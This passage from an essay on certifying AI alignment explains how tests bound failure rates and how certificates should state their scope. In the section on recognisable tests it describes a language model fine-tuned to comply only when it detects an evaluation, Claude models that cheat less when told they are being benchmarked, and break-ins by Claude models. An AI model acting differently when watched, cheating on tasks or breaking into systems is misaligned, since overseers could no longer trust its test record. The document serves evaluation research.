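In each state, the human's best actions must then also be better than the alternatives by the agent's rewards. Each comparison gives one inequality for the agent's weights, and the human can compute the whole list in advance:

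Δw′ > 0

Here w′ is the list of the agent's weights, and each row of Δ is the difference in expected features between a best action and a worse one. An agent whose weights satisfy every inequality is aligned. The tester can establish these inequalities from the agent's preferences between possible routes, without seeing the weights.

The tests can be very short. In one small grid world, the reward was 50 for reaching the goal, -1 for an ordinary square and -50 for water. Two questions were enough to certify any rational agent: whether it preferred reaching the goal to visiting more ordinary squares, and whether it preferred crossing ordinary squares to crossing water.

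Brown and colleagues also prove that two designed environments can certify approximate alignment across infinitely many others with the same states and rewards. As in Amin and Singh's experiments, the agent can stay where it is or take a gamble between the best and worst states. The tester makes each gamble slightly worse than staying in one environment and slightly better in the other, as measured by the human's rewards. An aligned agent should always stay in the first and always gamble in the second. An agent that passes both tests must value every state almost exactly as the human does.

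The assumption that the agent is rational matters most, because it lets the tester generalize from the agent's behavior in two environments to all the others. This assumption, like Amin and Singh's theorem, requires an agent that pursues one goal everywhere. The CoinRun network doesn't qualify, because it follows a fixed rule from pictures to actions. A tester who asks an agent for its preferences also has to assume that it answers truthfully.

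The results are weaker when people can't write down their own rewards. In a driving simulation with a simulated human, the best tests classified every agent correctly, one of them with only six questions. But in a pilot study that used real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, represent what people want without assuming rationality. They use a large population of separate requirements, each with its own situations, measure of failure and acceptable limit. For a self-driving car, one requirement might concern ordinary roads and another rare hazards. Good performance on ordinary roads can't make up for failing the hazard requirement, as it could if the two were averaged. This partly addresses the problem of a model that fails rarely but gravely.

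The evaluator draws requirements at random, tests the model on fresh examples of each, and accepts it only if it passes them all. Suppose failure is measured from 0 to 1, and the evaluator wants to show with 95% confidence that the model exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on at most 0.1% of requirements. Under Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's formulas, the evaluator needs 5,992 requirements with 35 examples each, or about 210,000 examples. The number of requirements is about twice the number of trials needed under the rule of three, because 35 examples are guaranteed only about a 50% chance of exposing a violation.

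The guarantee is relative to the population of requirements, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out. If every requirement for CoinRun used levels from the original generator, the agent could pass all 5,992 and still ignore moved coins. It would almost certainly fail if the population included enough requirements about coins in other places. People using the method therefore still have to think of what might matter, but they can write many specific requirements instead of one perfect objective.

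Other work tries to certify what an agent knows. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if there is no limit on how complex goals can be, an imperfect agent's failure rate on some of them will be arbitrarily close to 100%. But strong performance on some goals can certify that the corresponding part of the agent's world model is accurate. This could help justify an assumption like Bellot and colleagues' grounding, though it would not show what the agent uses its knowledge for.

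### Tests that the agent can recognize

A bound from tests applies to real use only if the agent would behave the same way in both. An agent that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently in real use. The tests then form a separate distribution, and a clean record covers only situations that look like tests.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, illustrates this with an imaginary grid world in which an agent has to get past lava. Blue guardrails surround the safe bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half the layouts in real use. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another relies on the guardrails and makes mistakes when they are missing. A third treats the guardrails as a sign that it is being tested, and takes a risky shortcut through the lava when it doesn't see them. All three could pass every test. The rule of three would then put their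 failure rate below 0.3%, which would be correct for layouts with guardrails.

The agent that blunders doesn't intend to deceive anyone, but its tests are just as misleading. Santos-Grueiro proves that no behavioral test can distinguish between agents that behave identically throughout the test, whatever they do elsewhere. This is close to being true by definition. A second result is more useful because it limits how different an agent's behavior in tests and in use can be:

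V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference between any behavior's probability in tests and its probability in use. I is the amount of information the agent's inputs carry about whether it is being tested or used. If the inputs carry no such information, each behavior must be equally likely in both.

A little information is enough to undermine a strict bound. Suppose one clue in the inputs lets an agent guess whether it is being tested with 55% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Then I is about 0.005 and V can be as high as 0.1. A behavior that never occurs in tests could occur in 10% of real use, a hundred times the 0.1% limit that 3,000 clean trials seemed to guarantee. If the clue is right 90% of the time, the limit on V is about 0.86, which hardly constrains the agent.

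Using only ordinary training on examples, Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt clearly signaled an evaluation and to behave differently in equivalent contexts without the signal. This shows that such a model can exist, and developers of the most capable models now have evidence of something similar arising unintentionally.

Anthropic published results of this kind for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) recounts that an investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behavior, and a judge then scored how far the model treated the situation as a test. In 43% of transcripts, the score indicated that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.

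cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, either in direction or in size. Without one, a reader can't correct the audit's results. The mixture bound shows how much depends on this. If real use resembled the audit and those 43% of transcripts counted as untested, the bound on the failure rate would be above 43%, however good the record was. This is surely far too pessimistic, because real use doesn't resemble an audit and awareness can shape a choice without making it better. But only a measurement of the effect could justify a much lower figure.

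Evaluators can measure how test awareness affects a model's behavior by telling the model that it is being tested and seeing what changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) does this with a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%, so an evaluator who included that line would have measured about a fifth of the cheating that occurred without it. The same line made little difference to the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The comparison comes from a single environment, and peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative.

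Anthropic had acknowledged the general problem before it released Mythos 5.2. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Goal misgeneralization is also harder to test for when a model can recognize tests. Researchers exposed the CoinRun agent's misgeneralized goal by putting it in a level unlike any it had seen in training. That agent couldn't suspect a test, but a capable language model might infer from a strange situation that somebody had invented it. The tests that go furthest beyond training, which would otherwise be the most informative, may therefore be the easiest to recognize.

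### From a record to a claim

Each kind of evidence directly supports a claim about a specified range of situations. Calling the agent aligned without specifying a range requires a further assumption, which needs support from elsewhere.

| Evidence | Claim it supports directly | What "aligned", without a range, would also require |
|---|---|---|
| n clean, independent trials | The failure rate is below about 3/n in situations like those in the trials | All use will resemble the trials |
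| Clean trials, with a known share of new situations | The failure rate is below the trials' bound plus that share | Failures are rare in the new situations too |
| Decisions and results from before a known shift | The agent won't make a certain decision after the shift, if the guaranteed gap is positive and it has a known goal and an accurate model | The same holds for every harmful decision and every shift that matters |
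| A perfect score in ambiguous training | The agent's behavior fits the intended goal on the training distributions | This kind of training tends to produce the intended goal, or evidence from inside the agent points to it |
| A pass on a value alignment test | The agent is aligned in the environments the test covers, if it is rational | The agent really is rational, and the test covers all the environments that matter |
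| Good behavior in tests the agent can recognize | The agent behaves well when a situation looks like a test | Recognition makes no difference to its behavior |

To call the CoinRun agent aligned without limiting the claim to a range of conditions, its developers could have assumed that it was pursuing the coin, which was probably false. They could instead have assumed that the coin would always be at the right-hand end of the level, which they had the power to ensure.

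## Writing a certificate and revising it after a failure

The CoinRun developers could keep the coin at the right-hand end only if everyone who ran the agent knew it had to stay there. That requirement therefore belongs in the agent's certificate, the written claim that the agent will behave acceptably within a stated scope.

### What the issuer has to state

A certificate first has to identify the agent. For CoinRun, a copy of the weights is enough. For a language-model agent, the issuer should also limit how long a run can last, because a running instance can drift from its instructions while its weights stay the same. The rest of the certificate should cover six things:

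- The definition of alignment. Test results can directly support a claim about behavior, but a claim about what the agent is trying to do needs other evidence. Readers can't judge the evidence until they know which claim it is for.
- The range of situations, in terms an operator can check. "The training distribution" means little to a customer who has never seen it, whereas anyone can check whether the coin is next to the right-hand wall. If the claim is about an average, the issuer also has to state how common each kind of situation is.
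- The evidence, including how the testers chose their trials and whether the agent could have recognized them as tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. Carlsmith uses the term "accessible behavioral profile" for an AI's behavior on all the inputs that people can safely and practically test. Tests can't directly show anything outside that profile.
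- The assumptions behind any claim that goes further than the tests. If the developers expect the agent to cope with longer levels, they should call this an expectation. A failure on a long level then refutes the expectation and leaves the test results intact.
- How somebody will notice a shift. This requires a named person or program that checks for it, and a rule about how often.
- What ends the certificate's validity, such as further training, a new level generator or an expiry date.

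### Two certificates for CoinRun

Suppose, with invented figures, that testers run the finished agent on 3,000 new levels from the training generator and it collects the coin on 2,940 of them. One developer issues an open certificate:

> The CoinRun agent is aligned. It goes for the coin. In tests on 3,000 new levels, it collected the coin 98% of the time.

Another developer uses the same results to write a limited certificate:

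> The agent with the attached weights collects the coin on at least 97% of levels from the training generator, which always puts the coin at the right-hand end. This is a claim about the agent's behavior, not its goal. We hold it with 95% confidence because the agent collected the coin on 2,940 of 3,000 independently drawn levels. We make no claim about other levels. Before each level, the operator's software checks where the coin is and keeps the agent from playing if the coin is not at the right-hand end. This certificate lapses if anyone retrains the agent or changes the generator.

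Then somebody moves the coin, and the agent runs past it on level after level. The open certificate states no range, so a customer could reasonably take it to cover these levels, and so read, it is false. It was also false when it was issued, because the agent had the same weights then and would have run past the same coins. If the developer had retrained the agent since then, the missed coins would show only that the claim was false now.

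The developer could object that "aligned" was meant to cover only levels like those in the tests. The wording allows this defense, but if we accept it, no failure on any other kind of level could count against the certificate, which would then be of little use to a customer.

The limited certificate remains true because the agent still collects the coin on at least 97% of the levels the certificate covers. But the certificate does not justify using the agent on the new levels. If the agent played them anyway, the operator's check must have failed or never run, and that needs fixing even though the certificate was correct.

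A limited certificate can also be false. If the agent collected only 150 of the next 200 coins placed at the right-hand end, bad luck would be a very unlikely explanation, and the developers would have to withdraw the claim.

### Withdrawing copies and rechecking approvals

If we judge in retrospect that the failed agent was never aligned, then every copy with the same weights has the same fault. A copy that has played ordinary levels for a year without trouble is no safer on a level with a moved coin than the copy that failed. The developers should therefore withdraw every copy, including those with perfect records.

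They should also recheck other agents they approved by the same method. For CoinRun, this means every agent tested only on levels from its own training generator. Some will probably pass, such as an agent trained on levels where the coin's position varied.

Checking old records can be a large job and still miss things. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by Claude models found three but missed a set of transcripts in which the models had also had internet access. The company came across these in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. It scanned them for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further cases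 of similar or worse severity.

This kind of search finds only failures that have already happened. The CoinRun agent's training records contain no level on which it ran past a moved coin, so the developers could search all of them and find nothing wrong. To recheck an approval, they would have to test the agent in the kind of situation that the original tests left out.

### Restricting use and noticing a shift

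An indexed verdict allows copies to stay in use as long as they remain within the range. Even a mediocre check may be enough when failures are cheap. Take the invented agent that collects 99% of coins in the usual place and 40% of moved coins, and suppose that a tenth of its levels have a moved coin. Its overall success rate is 93.1%, below the required 95%. Now suppose that a program recognizes a share *d* of the levels with a moved coin and keeps the agent from playing them. Among the levels the agent still plays, the share with a moved coin is

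0.1(1 − d) / (1 − 0.1d)

The agent meets the standard if this share is at most about 6.8%, so the program needs to catch only about 35% of the moved coins. If it catches 95%, the agent's success rate rises to 98.7%.

The program should not depend on the agent's internal state, because calls for help based on that state came too late in Trinh and Nguyen's experiments. A separate program that reads the coin's coordinates from the game would avoid this problem.

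Checking the agent's inputs doesn't always work either. Alice's requests stayed the same when the pandemic began, so her assistant's developers would have had to watch the results instead. For example, they could have counted how often she turned down its suggestions. This takes longer because some suggestions have to go wrong before anyone notices.

### When to do both

Restricting use is not enough when even one failure is intolerable. Out of every 10,000 levels, the 95% check in the example would still let through 50 with a moved coin, and the agent would miss about 30 coins. That hardly matters in a game, but if each missed coin stood for a break-in at a real company, the developers would have to withdraw the agent until they had corrected its behavior or made the check far more reliable.

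They also need to do both when they don't know what caused the failure, since they can't restrict an agent to a safe range until they have found one. Carlsmith points out that if an AI does something worrying on inputs that are safe to test, researchers can vary those inputs intensively to isolate the cause. A sensible order is to suspend every copy, find the cause, and then issue a narrower certificate if there is a range in which the agent can be trusted.

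If an agent behaves well only while it thinks people are watching, its developers can't keep it within a safe range by checking where the coin is. Every other agent that passed the same tests under observation also needs to be re-examined.

| What the investigation finds | Copies in use | Other approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, and the certificate covered the situation | Withdraw every copy | Recheck those that used the same method |
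| Same weights, and the situation was outside the certificate's range | Keep them within the range and repair the check | Make sure that other agents' checks work |
| Someone had trained the agent further | Withdraw the altered copies | Recheck agents that had the same further training |
| The agent drifted during a long run | Stop the run and shorten the limit | Retest other agents on long runs |
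| Cause unknown | Suspend every copy | Issue no new approvals by that method for now |

The first two rows can both apply to one agent. If investigators find that the limited CoinRun certificate was sound but customers received the open one, the developers should withdraw the agent from everyone who might move the coin. Other customers could keep using it under the limited certificate.

### The conditions in which a car may drive itself

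Makers of automated vehicles already limit their claims in this way. A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive itself, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) describes how the taxi company Waymo began in clearly marked areas of suburban Phoenix, with safety drivers on board. The roads there were new and laid out on a grid, and the weather was reliably sunny.

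By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. The phrase "on the same roads" limits the comparison to places where the cars have driven. Without it, the claim would also cover icy mountain passes, which the figures don't support.

If a self-driving car's makers exclude blizzards from its operating conditions, its inability to drive in one doesn't show that it was defective all along. But people still expect it to respond safely when it meets conditions outside that range. On the usual engineering scale of driving automation, a Level 4 vehicle must be able to bring itself to a safe stop if it can't continue, without relying on a person to take over. A certificate for an AI agent could similarly require the agent to stop or hand over its work when the check detects a shift.

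Engineers already know to list rain and darkness when they define a car's domain, but an AI agent's developers may not think to list a condition like the coin's position.

### Intended purpose and substantial modification

The European Union's AI Act uses two terms that serve some of the functions of a certificate. An AI system's intended purpose is the use its provider has in mind, including the context and conditions of use that the provider describes in instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, confirms, in explaining when a system performs a safety function, that the provider determines the intended purpose.

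Including sales materials discourages providers from making broad claims to customers and narrow ones to regulators. If the CoinRun developers advertised "an agent that collects coins", it would be hard for them to argue later that they meant it only for coins at the right-hand end.

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 3 defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that was not foreseen or planned for in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose. A recital, an explanatory passage that the German data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces from the 2024 text, adds that a system with a new intended purpose should count as a new system and undergo a new assessment.

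Further training of the kind that altered GPT-4o could easily meet this definition if GPT-4o were part of a high-risk system. Moving the coin does not seem to meet it, because the agent itself doesn't change, and neither does a pandemic that leaves Alice's assistant and its stated purpose unchanged. The term therefore suits changes that support a time-indexed verdict better than shifts in the agent's surroundings. The Act addresses those shifts mainly through other duties, including a requirement that providers monitor high-risk systems after sale.

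The same recital contains an exception for agents that continue to learn in use. Their changes are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and had them assessed. To qualify, the developers of the tree-chopping agent would have had to predict its greedy phase. If they had predicted only that it would get better at chopping, the exception would probably not cover what happened.

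Providers still have little established practice to follow. According to the July 2026 regulation, there have been delays in preparing technical standards and setting up assessment frameworks in EU countries. Article 96 requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on how to apply the rules on substantial modification.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The developers of the most capable models publish something closer to a certificate for an AI agent. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains definitions, a coverage date, claims and limitations. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

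The report makes a weaker claim about context-dependent misalignment than about pervasive misalignment. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. For severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts, it claims that the expected harm is low, but warns that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The CoinRun agent's failure was context-dependent.

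Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed these claims for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

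These conclusions are compatible, because a claim about risk is not a claim about alignment. If m is the probability that a model is severely misaligned and c is the probability that such a model would manage to cause a catastrophe, then

risk = m × c

Suppose c is 0.1%. The risk is then at most 0.1% even if the model is certain to be misaligned, so nobody can work out m from the low risk alone. If c rises to 10% for a more capable later model, its developers can still claim that the risk is at most 0.1% only if they show that m is at most 1%, and the argument from limited capabilities doesn't help them show that.

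A certificate based on limited capabilities should therefore lapse when capabilities grow. Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks after the misalignment review, concerns the risk that models will automate research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

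Earlier reports stated which models they covered. In 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and for future models within a specified scope. METR agreed that the risk was low, again partly because the models' capabilities were limited. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model" automating research was very low. METR (2026) accepted this conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate.

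Covering all less capable models makes sense for that claim, because a weaker model should also be worse at automating research. The same wording wouldn't work in a certificate of alignment, which would need separate evidence for each model because a less capable model can easily be less aligned.

In the August report, Anthropic's case against undiscovered pervasive misalignment does rest partly on its experience with earlier models. If one of those models turned out to have been misaligned all along, Anthropic would have to reconsider this argument for every later model whose assessment relied on it.

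Jurkovic and colleagues describe their misalignment review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and its feedback changed none of the conclusions. The later review of automated research drew on much more non-public data, but that doesn't make the misalignment review more thorough.

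### How certificates lose their scope

People most often lose the scope of a result when they summarize it. "METR's best guess is that misalignment risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, mainly because their capabilities were limited" easily becomes "METR agrees that the risk is low". Without the date and the reason, a reader may apply the result to a newer and more capable model. Another careless paraphrase turns it into "METR found that Anthropic's models are aligned", which is false. The section heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low" in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is better. It also omits the date and the reason, but it keeps the doubts about the method and makes clear that the finding is about risk.

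Companies often keep a product's name when they replace the model behind it, and customers may assume that the old certificate still applies. A certificate should therefore never identify an agent by name alone.

Narrowing the range after a failure produces a new certificate, so the developer can't claim that the original was right all along. If the CoinRun developer adds "with the coin at the right-hand end" to the open certificate after the coin has moved, the new wording is true, but the original was still false, and the developer should tell customers who relied on it.

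If the level generator changes, the limited certificate lapses for every agent that has one, including an agent that would collect every coin on the new levels. The lapse means only that nobody has yet shown how the agent behaves there, which the developers can find out by testing it. Some people mistakenly treat the lapse as evidence of misalignment.
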